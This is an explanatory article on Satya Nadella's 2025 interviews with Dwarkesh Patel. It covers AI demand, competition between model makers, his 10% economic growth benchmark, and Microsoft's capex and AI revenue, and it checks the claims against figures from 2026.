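# Satya Nadella on AI demand, revenue and economic growth: the 2025 interviews with Dwarkesh Patel

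## What were the two interviews, and how does Nadella think the AI business works?

Satya Nadella is the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, the company behind Windows, Office and the cloud service Azure. In 2025 he gave two long interviews to Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI. Much of the discussion was about which companies will profit from AI and how far spending on it should run ahead of revenue. Nadella has a stake in these questions because Microsoft rents computing to AI developers, invested early in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and sells its own AI assistants under the name Copilot.

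Dwarkesh Patel released the earlier interview, *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 19 February 2025. About 25 of its 76 minutes, near the start, cover who will profit from AI, why Nadella would rather look for 10% economic growth than for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can), and how falling prices affect demand. Most of the rest covers video games, the law, safety and a quantum chip that Microsoft had just announced.

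The later interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 12 November 2025 and runs for 87 minutes. It took place in Atlanta, where Nadella and Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud and AI business, showed the interviewers around Fairwater 2, a new AI data centre. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, joined as a second interviewer and supplied most of the figures. Nearly all of the conversation is about money, but the last part is about whether other countries will trust American suppliers.

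Both interviews require some vocabulary. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres worldwide and rent out computing, storage and software. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable AI models. Training builds a model, and inference is running the finished model for users, who usually pay by the token, a small unit of text. Both need capital expenditure, or capex, spending on long-lived assets that here are mostly data centres, chips and servers. Dylan Patel put the hyperscalers' capex for 2026 at $500 billion. AI companies often describe their sales by an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $100 million of services last month has a run rate of $1.2 billion, regardless of its sales in earlier months.

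### Three layers

When Dwarkesh Patel asked in February where AI would create value, Nadella started with the data centre and worked up. He was most confident about computing. He understood OpenAI's Sam Altman and others to believe that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power. If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the computing power, and whoever can supply a lot of it does well. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, add to the demand because one person can start a program that starts many more.

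The models sit above computing, and the applications sit above the models. Nadella found the picture "a little fuzzy" at the model layer. By November he was calling the application layer scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, data, memory and permissions. Microsoft has a business in all three layers. Nadella wants each to compete on its merits, and he does not expect any company to win by owning the whole stack.

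### Why he expects several winners

Nadella expects companies to buy AI models from more than one supplier. When he started work on Azure, investors told him that Amazon had already won the cloud. But he had by then competed against Oracle and IBM for corporate server business, and had concluded that companies will not put up with a single supplier. He thinks consumer markets are different, and named ChatGPT as a product that had turned an early lead into a lasting one.

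Nadella thinks open-source models, which anyone can download and run, will limit the model makers' power. He learned from Windows that a closed operating system ends up with an open-source complement, and he expects the same in AI, with perhaps a few closed models and an open one good enough to stop any of them from taking the whole market. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel that a company with its own application and data could take a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model), train it further on that data, and move most of its tasks to it.

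He also expects governments to step in. In February he argued that if AI is as powerful as people claim, states will not simply let private companies spread it across the world. In November Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI might end up like semiconductors, which countries would like to make themselves but buy from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, because its chips are better. Nadella answered that countries will want several models, including an open one, so that they can move their data between them. Dylan Patel objected that no such choice exists for chips, and that TSMC's plant in Arizona does not replace any significant fraction of its Taiwanese production. Nadella granted that nobody can move the plants quickly, but thought the pandemic had taught governments to insist on resilience. The chip example is still awkward for him, because a government's wish for a second supplier does not create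 a good one. His argument therefore depends on the previous one, that open-source models will stay close to the best.

Nadella's remaining argument is that model makers will keep needing a hyperscaler because AI chips alone are not enough. A model also needs storage to keep track of its work, and agents need ordinary processors to run programs. This is a better defence of the computing layer than of competition between models, since a single dominant lab could rent storage too. Nadella weakened the argument further in November, when he said that any company with large enough needs will become a hyperscaler on its own.

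### Who keeps the profit

Several winners can all be very profitable, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in February. He said that people once dismissed the cloud as a chip in a box, but hyperscalers still found ways to earn excellent margins on it. A lab whose AI helps to build better AI, he suggested, might entrench its lead in a similar way. Nadella agreed that "at scale, nothing is commodity" and defended only the narrower claim that there would be more than one winner.

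In November he went further and suggested that model companies may suffer a "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overpaid. Nadella meant that a lab can do all the hard and expensive work, but if someone then copies its model and makes it a commodity, the profit goes to whoever owns the data and the scaffolding.

Dylan Patel answered by pointing to Anthropic. Its gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running its models, had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025. Over the same year, the number of Chinese open-source models had grown, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had all become competitive. Under Nadella's theory, margins should shrink in these conditions.

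Nadella replied that an application builder can always switch if a lab charges too much: "I'll substitute you". But he conceded that simply wrapping someone else's model had probably failed as a way to build a successful company, and he had already said the whole question could be argued both ways. He gave Excel Agent as an example of something better than a wrapper. Microsoft put an OpenAI model inside the Office system and taught it Excel's formulas and tools so that it can find and fix its own mistakes.

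Later figures support Dylan Patel's view. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* then highlighted a margin of 85%. That figure and the 60% of a year earlier may not include the same costs, so treating them as one series would be a mistake. Still, a business selling a commodity would not normally earn a margin close to 85%.

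### GitHub Copilot's shrinking share

The interviewers also cited figures for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. Dylan Patel estimated that at the end of 2024 it made up almost the entire market for AI coding tools, with a run rate of about $500 million. By his estimates, a year later Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and the start-up product Cursor each had a run rate of around $1 billion, OpenAI's Codex had $700–800 million, and the whole market had reached $5–6 billion. Copilot's share had fallen to less than a quarter.

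Nadella did not dispute this. He told the two interviewers that Microsoft has "no birthright" to the market, but that he would accept a decent share of a much larger one. Microsoft's share of the cloud is far lower than its former share of server software, but the cloud business is orders of magnitude bigger. He also noted that much of the code rival tools write ends up on GitHub, the code-hosting site Microsoft owns. He said Microsoft planned to offer rivals' agents there in a single subscription, which he compared to cable television.

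The estimates support Nadella on revenue, since Copilot roughly doubled its sales while losing share. They also imply that about nine-tenths of the market's growth went to other companies. Dylan Patel put the growth of code hosting at only 10 to 20% a year, in a year when coding agents grew tenfold.

An extra user of ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing, but an extra user of an AI tool consumes computing power with every request. Nadella treated this as a question of pricing, with a subscription entitling the customer to a certain amount of use. Microsoft had to act on this in 2026. In April, Microsoft (2026) listed heavier use of GitHub Copilot among the reasons for a lower gross margin in its cloud segment. It moved Copilot to usage-based billing in June, and on the July 2026 earnings call its finance chief, Amy Hood, reported that margins had improved through the quarter.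 Copilot had 50 million users by then. The bigger market did arrive, but under flat monthly prices, computing costs offset some of the benefit.

### If the models get much better

Dwarkesh Patel thought that Nadella was picturing models much as they were in 2025. He argued that a future AI that uses a computer as well as a person can would not need Microsoft's integration, because it could open any spreadsheet or move a company's data out of Office. Dylan Patel pointed out that labs were already training models to do such migrations.

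Nadella answered that Microsoft would then sell to the agents. An AI worker still needs a computer, an identity, storage, security and a record of what it has done, and Microsoft could charge for each agent as it now charges for each user. Agents would also use fewer tokens if they accessed the tools directly instead of working through the screen. His answer is plausible as long as companies have to supervise and audit their agents. But Nadella admitted that a model company might generate all of this software on demand, and said that Microsoft would be one such company too.

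The hardest case for Nadella was a model that learns on the job. Dwarkesh Patel argued that people become valuable through years of experience, but thousands of copies of such a model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned, which no person can do. Companies would choose the leading model because it was the best, and their use would improve it further.

Nadella agreed that if a single model were the most widely deployed in the world, saw all the data and learned continuously, that would be "game set match and you shut shop", but he doubted it would happen. He said companies were using several models for coding, and more of them every day, just as they use different databases for different purposes. He expected accumulated data to give some advantage, but not in every field, country and kind of customer at once.

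The disagreement is about how far learning in one job transfers to others. Nadella's comparison with databases holds up well if a model that has learned accounting in a thousand firms becomes no better at chip design, but not if skill transfers broadly. The variety he saw in 2025 is weak evidence either way, because none of the models then on sale learned continuously in the way Dwarkesh Patel described.

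### The evidence from 2026

Microsoft has since published figures relevant to the claim that companies will use many models. They cover Foundry, its service for building AI applications, which offers models from many developers. In January 2026, Microsoft reported that more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry. By April, that number had doubled in a quarter, more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model, and 5,000 had used open-source models.

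In July Microsoft said the number of customers building with several providers' models had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Nadella also argued for variety on the grounds that a company should not be "subject to the refusals of one model", according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. He was referring to a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and meant that a company may need one model to repair the damage done by another. In October, revenue from open-source models on Foundry had grown tenfold, according to a Chinese text of the next earnings call, 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026).

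The figures are moving in the direction Nadella predicted, but from a small base. Foundry had 100,000 customers in July, so the 10,000 who had used more than one model by April were perhaps a tenth of the total. The tenfold rise in open-source revenue came without a dollar figure. The bigger problem is that these are mostly counts of customers, so a bank that spends 95% of its budget with one lab and tries out another counts the same as one that splits its spending evenly. A proper test would need data on how companies divide their spending between model makers. Dylan Patel's coding estimates come closest, and they show four products of similar size, but they are estimates of product revenue. GitHub Copilot uses Anthropic's models among others, so part of Copilot's revenue reflects demand for a lab's models.

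Microsoft's own products provide better support for Nadella. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that 90% of Copilot queries now go through an automatic mode, which picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. Microsoft says one of its own small models matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. Microsoft, which owns the scaffolding, is making the substitution Nadella had threatened. This works where Microsoft already controls the application. Companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI do not use Microsoft's router for those purchases, and Foundry's customer counts exclude them.

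## Why does Nadella judge AI by economic growth rather than by AGI?

In February 2025 Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $13 billion a year. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that at the same growth rate this would reach $130 billion in about four years, and asked what Microsoft would do with so much intelligence. Nadella started with the economy rather than Microsoft's revenue. He said that if intelligence becomes abundant, it should first show up in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces.

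People in the AI industry often compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, and Nadella reasoned that if they are right, economic growth should speed up to match. Rich countries now grow by about 2% a year, which he took to be roughly zero after inflation. In his view, most of the gains should go to ordinary businesses that use AI to produce more, and technology companies will do well because their customers do. A lab that announces it has built AGI has not shown that any of this is happening, so he called such announcements "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

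Two of the figures behind this argument are wrong. Rich countries' growth of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation. In March 2025, at the annual meeting of the venture capital firm Madrona, Nadella suggested that 10% growth "may have been the peak of industrial revolution", according to Madrona's *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet*. Economic historians generally put British growth in that period at 1 to 3% a year. That growth was revolutionary because it continued for generations. AI could therefore matter as much as steam power did even if growth stayed far below Nadella's benchmark.

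### What 10% growth would mean

Nadella has also given different growth benchmarks. In a single answer in February, he mentioned 10%, then 7%, then 5% after inflation for the developed world, and finally 10% for the whole world. At Madrona, his benchmark was 10% for the developed world.

The lowest of these is ambitious but has precedents. Japan, West Germany and Italy grew by 5% or more a year for long stretches of the 1950s and 1960s, partly by adopting methods that American companies already used. Catching up also explains most growth of 7% or more today. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects India to grow by 7.0% in 2026 (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). The richest economies have no richer economies to catch up with, and none has ever sustained 10%.

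A target of 10% for the whole world is even harder to reach. Rich countries produce roughly 60% of the world's output. If they grew at 10% and everyone else at 4%, the world would grow at about 7.6%. If they grew at only 5%, everyone else would have to grow at 17.5% for the world to reach 10%.

Dwarkesh Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion. Starting from that figure, the three growth rates work out as follows:

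| Annual growth | Output added in the first year | Gain over a 3% trend | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3 trillion | none | 23 years | $134 trillion |
| 5% | $5 trillion | $2 trillion | 14 years | $163 trillion |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $7 trillion | 7 years | $259 trillion |

Dwarkesh Patel described 10% growth as an extra $10 trillion every year, and asked why Microsoft was not spending far more on data centres if it expected that. But the world economy already grows by about 3% a year, so AI would account for only about $7 trillion of the first year's increase. Because growth compounds, after six years the world would be producing about $58 trillion a year more than it would at 3% growth.

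Nadella thinks AI companies need some form of economic growth to earn enough from their investments. At Madrona, he imagined spending $100 billion on AI infrastructure and having to earn about $100 billion a year from it. Customers would pay that much only if they got several times as much value in return, and he did not think they could without growth across the economy.

This is a good argument for growth, but not for growth of 10%. Dylan Patel expected the hyperscalers to spend $500 billion in 2026. If customers gain three times what they pay, they would have to gain $1.5 trillion a year for their payments to cover that spending. That is about 1.5% of world output, or half of what the world economy adds in an ordinary year. If the hyperscalers spent the same amount again every year, the required gain would keep rising, but this would add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth,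 while reaching 10% would take about seven.

### Whether 10% growth requires AGI

Dwarkesh Patel doubted that growth and AGI were really alternatives. Wages make up around $60 trillion of the world economy, he said, and an increase of tens of trillions is so close to that total that AI would have to automate or supplement human labour on a very large scale. His point is stronger if the growth lasts, since after six years at 10% the additional output would be about as large as everything the world now pays its workers. That would probably require AI that can do most jobs. If so, Nadella had replaced one AGI benchmark with a stricter one, because the AI would have to both exist and be in use by businesses.

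Later in the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the definition because he does not think cognitive labour is a fixed set of tasks. He said an AI might sort his email, but he would then have the job of reviewing the three most important drafts. AI might eventually do that job too, he said, but by then there would be a third job to do.

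Dwarkesh Patel compared human workers to horses, which are still useful on some terrain but which nobody employs by the million. Nadella answered that people have valued cognitive labour in today's narrow sense for only about 200 years. That may be true, but it does not address the comparison. New kinds of transport work did not keep horses employed, because machines could do that work too. People's jobs depend on their learning each new task before AI does, or continuing to do it better, and Nadella assumed that they could.

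By June he had a fuller answer, which he gave on stage to Hard Fork (2026), a *New York Times* podcast. In the early 1980s, he said, nobody would have believed the world needed three and a half billion typists, yet billions of people now type all day in jobs with other names. He expects programmers to manage hundreds of agents and to be responsible for understanding code they did not write. He also argued that AI improves fastest where software can check the result, as in coding. Much of what people do with what they hear in a meeting leaves no record that an AI could learn from.

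This is at least a reason people might stay ahead. But it will weaken as companies record more of their work, and Microsoft's own products already transcribe meetings and store the contents. When the hosts asked whether most people would keep similar jobs or earn more, Nadella did not promise either.

His other replies to Dwarkesh Patel were about what societies will accept. Citing the economist David Autor, he said that a democracy cannot stay stable if capital earns a return and labour does not. He said people would have to place a higher value on other kinds of work, such as physical therapy. He has since warned more bluntly that AI companies need "social permission" and that the public will not tolerate talk of eliminating jobs (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*).

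GDP growth is a poor measure of whether labour is earning a return. Suppose the $100 trillion world economy grew at 10% a year for ten years while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30%. Total wages would rise from $60 trillion to $78 trillion, slightly less than if growth had stayed at 3% and labour had kept its share. The owners of capital would receive the other $181 trillion, up from $40 trillion. This outcome would easily meet Nadella's benchmark, though by his own account it might not be politically stable.

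Nadella sees the law as another limit. People own property, have rights and can be sued, and he thinks nobody can deploy a powerful AI until a person takes responsibility for what it does. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that at least one country might have looser laws. Nadella replied that the world knows how to deal with rogue states. But a country can regulate lightly without being a rogue state, as tax havens do. Liability may also slow deployment less than he implied, since one company or insurer could accept responsibility for thousands of AI agents.

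### How long it might take

Nadella expects much of the delay to come from inside companies. Before personal computers, he said, a multinational prepared its forecasts by fax. Somebody turned the faxes into a memo and sent it around the offices, people entered their numbers, and a forecast came out perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Then someone emailed a spreadsheet, and the whole procedure changed. He thinks AI will raise productivity when companies redesign their work in a similar way, and compared this to lean manufacturing, a method of continually removing waste from production.

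He made the same point to Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he said this was why companies might not see immediate productivity gains, and that start-ups would find it easier because they can design their work around AI from the beginning.

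In November 2025, Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after 70 years of diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. He said that what took 70 years then, or maybe 150, might now take 20 to 25, and that he would love to compress 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into 20.

These predictions imply very different growth rates. Suppose growth in the original averaged 1.5% a year. Fitting 70 years of that growth into 25 requires about 4.3% a year, close to his 5% benchmark. Fitting 200 years of it into 20 requires about 16% a year.

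Any of these timescales also makes the test less useful. If the growth may not arrive until the 2040s, weak growth in 2026 cannot show that Nadella is wrong, and a company deciding how many chips to buy next year needs another guide.

### GDP as a measure of AI

GDP still has advantages over an ordinary AI benchmark. Government statisticians calculate it, so a lab cannot train a model to score well on it, and a model that nobody uses does not affect it. In a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Nadella said the "true eval" (evaluation) of AI is what people manage to do with it in the real world. He admitted that the industry had perhaps underestimated how complicated deployment would be.

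But GDP leaves out a lot, such as the hour that a free chatbot answer saves someone, unless that person spends it on paid work. A war or an oil shock can also hide a gain from AI. The most awkward problem for Nadella is that GDP includes investment, so building a data centre raises it even if the building stands empty. He said in February 2025 that growth "can't just be supply-side". At Davos he again said he wanted more than growth from capital spending, but conceded that the developed world was mainly seeing growth of that kind.

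The IMF's October 2026 forecasts are broadly consistent with that. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported a "still sluggish" 3.1% for 2026, compared with 3.5% in 2025 and a forecast 3.4% in 2027. Advanced economies grew by 2.0% in 2025, and the IMF expects 2.1% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027. For the United States it expects 2.3% in both years, less than half of Nadella's lowest benchmark.

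So far, the IMF treats AI as a boost to demand, through spending on chips and data centres, and considers it too early to know whether higher productivity will follow. For example, it expects South Korea's growth to reach 3.3% in 2026 because foreigners are buying the country's semiconductors, which is the kind of AI-driven growth Nadella wanted to exclude. The IMF lists strong productivity among the reasons for American growth, along with consumer spending, government budgets and easy financial conditions.

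Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to American growth depend on how they treat imports. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. But the United States imports much of this equipment, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the net contribution was considerably smaller.

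Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to the economy. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that it would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of tasks in that time. That share looks low now that agents can do a day's worth of software work. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over about ten years. Nadella's 10% growth would require a gain of that size every year.

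Forecasters who expect growth as high as his, at 10% a year or more, generally assume that AI can replace most human labour, which would make it something very like AGI. This further supports Dwarkesh Patel's objection. Tom Davidson, for example, argued in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy that AI of that kind could plausibly bring growth of 30% a year.

### Nadella's later statements

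Nadella has continued to judge AI by economic growth. At Davos he said that one sign of a bubble would be if people talked only about technology companies. Later that month he told investors that the world was in the "beginning phases of AI diffusion and its broad GDP impact", according to Microsoft. In July CNN asked him whether AI was a bubble, and he answered that higher productivity had to lead to growth across the whole economy. Otherwise, he said, "we're not going to have this movie end well" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*).

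At Davos he also predicted that a country's growth would depend on how cheaply it can produce tokens. The IMF's growth forecasts of 2.3% for the United States and 1.1% for the euro area don't clearly support this. The IMF attributes the euro area's weakness to energy prices and low consumer confidence, and expensive energy hurts an economy with or without AI.

When the Hard Fork hosts reminded Nadella of the 10% benchmark and asked whether he had seen any acceleration, he did not point to any. He said that 10% growth was "definitely going to happen" once the marginal cost of a token matched its marginal value, meaning that companies would use AI until one more token was worth just what it cost. The obstacle was "token maxing", using as much AI as possible regardless of the result, which he admitted to doing himself.

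Cutting waste would help, but it would not guarantee 10% growth or any other rate. Companies already try to buy electricity only when it is worth the price, yet their economies grow at about 2%. The growth rate depends on how much value AI adds and how quickly that value rises.

In December Nadella applied the same reasoning to individual tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, reported his advice that companies ask how much intelligence a task is worth before choosing a model. Nadella also wrote that current models are capable enough for much everyday office work. If he is right, better models alone will not bring the growth he is waiting for in offices, and its pace will depend on how quickly companies reorganise their work.

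## How does Nadella decide how much to build, and what does Microsoft's AI revenue show?

Nadella relies on revenue rather than economic growth to decide how much computing to build. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that Microsoft had already taken enough risk on the theory that customers would come once the computing existed. He said that at some point supply and demand "have to map".

Nadella accepts that supply and demand may not match at every moment, but he requires past investment to be producing sales today. A company that meets this condition can invest again, even exponentially, because it has some evidence that demand is keeping pace. Nadella therefore watches revenue from inference, which he called a "governor", like the device that stops an engine from running too fast. Inference revenue is a better guide than training revenue because a lab can pay to train a model that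 nobody uses.

In November he made an exception for research. The equipment loses its value in about five years, so Dwarkesh Patel asked what a hyperscaler should do if it expected powerful AI in 2040 while someone like Sam Altman expected it in three years. Nadella answered that a company should set aside computing for research and treat it as an R&D expense. He suggested increasing that computing tenfold over some period, perhaps 16 months or two years. He called the rest "demand driven" and said a company may build ahead of demand if it has a plausible plan for demand to catch up.

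This exception could become large. Growing tenfold takes growth of 3.2 times a year over two years, or 5.6 times a year over 16 months. Microsoft's AI revenue has grown more slowly than either rate. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, which narrows the gap, but research could still take a growing share of the budget with no revenue to limit it.

### Why not $800 billion?

In February, Dwarkesh Patel thought the rule was too cautious for someone who talked about 10% growth. Microsoft was planning to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. Patel asked whether it shouldn't be spending $800 billion if computing was the main bottleneck to such growth. He pointed out that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, before OpenAI had a product to sell, and that the railway builders of the Industrial Revolution had not waited for ticket revenue.

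"There was a lot of money lost," Nadella replied, and Patel agreed. British railway investment peaked at around 7% of national output in 1847, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their value. But the track stayed useful for generations, while AI chips last five or six years. An investor who was right about AI but five years early would still have the buildings and power connections, but many of the chips would be obsolete.

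Microsoft now spends about two-thirds of its capex on chips and servers, and the rest on assets that last 15 years or more. If it had split $800 billion in the same way, and the chips had lasted five years, depreciation alone would have added roughly $124 billion a year to its costs. Microsoft's total operating profit was about $128 billion in that fiscal year, and its AI business had a run rate of $13 billion.

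Patel's better point was that current revenue reflects demand for existing models. If the next model is far more valuable than GPT-4, sales of GPT-4 are a poor guide to how much computing the next one will need. Nadella replied only that computing pays off when it can both train the next big model and serve it to customers. His later exception for research comes closer to answering Patel, since Microsoft could bet on the next model from its R&D budget and add capacity to serve it as customers arrived. But a data centre takes years to plan and build, so a sudden jump in demand would leave Microsoft short of capacity.

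Nadella also expected other companies, as well as countries, to overspend. "There will be overbuild," he said. Microsoft builds some of its capacity and leases the rest, and he was "thrilled" to be leasing a lot in 2027 and 2028 because he expected all the building to bring prices down. Other investors would then bear much of the loss from overbuilding.

### Would cheaper tokens increase demand?

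Falling prices hurt a company that owns data centres unless its customers buy much more, and Nadella expects that they will. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, he posted about Jevons' paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places.

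Whether the same happens with AI depends on how strongly customers respond to price. If the price of a token halves and customers use 2.8 times as many tokens, they spend 40% more in total. If they use only 1.4 times as many, they spend 30% less. Microsoft therefore needs usage to more than double each time the price halves for its revenue from tokens to grow.

Patel doubted that price was keeping people from using AI more. He said tokens already cost him about two cents per million, and he would gain little if they cost a hundredth of that. He wanted smarter models, and would happily pay 100 times as much for one.

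Nadella said that models have to become both better and cheaper, and gave the cloud as a precedent. Microsoft sold little database software in India when customers had to buy licences and servers, but the market there became far bigger once they could rent computing by the hour. He thought that cheap tokens for health care could have a similar effect in developing countries. In November he added that Microsoft had once feared the cloud would make it less profitable, because it would have to pay the running costs for the same Office users. Instead, he said, the market "expanded like crazy".

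The two men had different customers in mind. A person can read a chatbot's answers for only so many hours a day, but a company can keep adding agents as long as each is worth its cost. The evidence from 2026 fits both views. In July Microsoft reported that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot systems since the start of the year, so it needed four times the usage to keep the same chips busy, yet it was still short of capacity. Jevons would have predicted this, but the models also improved over those months, which Patel said would bring in customers.

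GitHub Copilot's results lend a little more support to Patel's view. Usage-based billing raised costs for heavy users, but Microsoft reported a quarterly gain of over 60% in Copilot revenue.

### Microsoft's AI revenue

Microsoft has published a total for its AI business only occasionally. The January 2025 figure is the one Patel used in the interview.

| Date announced | AI run rate | Growth in a year | Implied run rate a year earlier |
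|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | above $13 billion | 175% | $4.7 billion |
| April 2026 | above $37 billion | 123% | $16.6 billion |

Patel's path, a tenfold rise in four years, requires revenue to multiply by about 1.8 each year. This was already a cautious assumption, because at 175% annual growth, which multiplies revenue by 2.75 each year, Microsoft would have reached $130 billion in a little over two years. In the 15 months between the two announcements, the run rate multiplied by about 2.3 a year.

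| Growth per year from January 2025 | Run rate in April 2026 | Date it reaches $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (Patel's path) | $27 billion | January 2029 |
| 2.3 times (actual) | $37 billion | October 2027 |
| 3 times | $51 billion | March 2027 |

Microsoft was therefore $10 billion ahead of Patel's path, but growing more slowly than in 2024. If growth keeps slowing, Microsoft will reach $130 billion after October 2027.

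Microsoft gave no new total for AI revenue with its July results, and the business highlights in its *FY27 Q1* release, from October, do not include one. It has not published a breakdown either. In October 2024, Nadella told investors that the AI business, then approaching $10 billion a year, was all inference, which would make its revenue the measure he uses in his rule.

Much of this revenue appears to come from OpenAI. Microsoft's annual filing shows that it took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* put this at more than half of Microsoft's AI sales, and probably about 70%. The 70% estimate fits the AI business's reported growth rate, since steady growth at that rate would have brought in about $34 billion over those 12 months. This assumes that Microsoft counts everything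 OpenAI pays as AI revenue.

All other customers would then have paid about $10 billion. Microsoft had 20 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot in April. At the list price of $30 a month each, those would bring in $7.2 billion a year before discounts, so Copilot could account for a large part of that $10 billion.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has since risen sharply. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that it reached $10 billion in July–September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That is an annual rate of $40 billion, more than Microsoft's entire AI business in April. Microsoft had not received all of it in cash, and the amount OpenAI owed rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion over the quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026).

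This weakens revenue as a test of demand. Nadella wanted proof that computing was turning into "real value to customers", but OpenAI can pay for computing with its investors' money as well as with its sales. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in July–September 2025. On the April 2026 call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked who was paying for all this, since neither companies' technology budgets nor GDP growth seemed to be rising. Nadella said the money would come from businesses whose agents had cut a cost or raised revenue. That may well describe Copilot's customers, but most of Microsoft's AI revenue came directly from OpenAI.

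### The labs' forecasts

In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella whether he believed the AI labs' own forecasts of $100 billion in revenue in 2027–28, with revenue growing two- to threefold a year. Nadella said that independent labs trying to raise money "have to put some numbers out there" so that they can pay for computing. He did not object, saying that somebody had to take the risk and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both shown traction. He also mentioned that Microsoft had "a massive book of business with these chaps", which gave him a reason not to criticize their forecasts.

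The forecasts soon looked more realistic than his answer implied. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its run rate at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its run rate had passed $30 billion, more than triple the roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. If both run rates only doubled every year from those levels, Anthropic's would reach $100 billion around the end of 2027 and OpenAI's in the spring of 2028. Earning $100 billion over a full year would take somewhat longer.

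Microsoft's own plans now depend partly on these forecasts. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages almost $7 billion a year, and Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers total at least $389.9 billion. The contract gives Microsoft the demand plan Nadella asked for, but Anthropic can honour it only if its revenue keeps growing. OpenAI is in a similar position, since by the autumn of 2026 it was paying Microsoft alone at twice the rate it was earning revenue at the end of 2025.

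### Was Microsoft too cautious?

Microsoft has still spent heavily in absolute terms. Its capex was about $145 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in June, up from about $88 billion the year before.

| Quarter | Capex | Azure's growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | 40% |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | 39% |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | 40% |
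| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion | 43% |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | 48% |

Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft's spending in the latest quarter was below its forecast of more than $50 billion. In April, Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion in the 2026 calendar year, and in July it lowered this to about $175 billion. It had decided that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, which under accounting rules moves many future leases out of capex, so the lower figure does not mean that it planned to build less. To reach $175 billion, Microsoft would have to spend about $57 billion from October to December.

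Even so, Microsoft's capex is still far below the $800 billion Patel suggested. Herrera put the combined 2026 capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion, so even the four together will probably spend less than that.

Azure's revenue gives a rough test of Nadella's rule, because some of Microsoft's capex serves its own products and research. Azure's revenue rose by at least $29 billion in fiscal 2026, or about 33 cents for every dollar of capex in the previous year. At the same ratio, the $145 billion spent in fiscal 2026 should bring in about $48 billion of extra revenue in fiscal 2027. In July–September, Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion, about $10.8 billion more than a year earlier, or $43 billion more at an annual rate. That is slightly less than the $48 billion needed to keep pace with spending, but revenue growth was accelerating.

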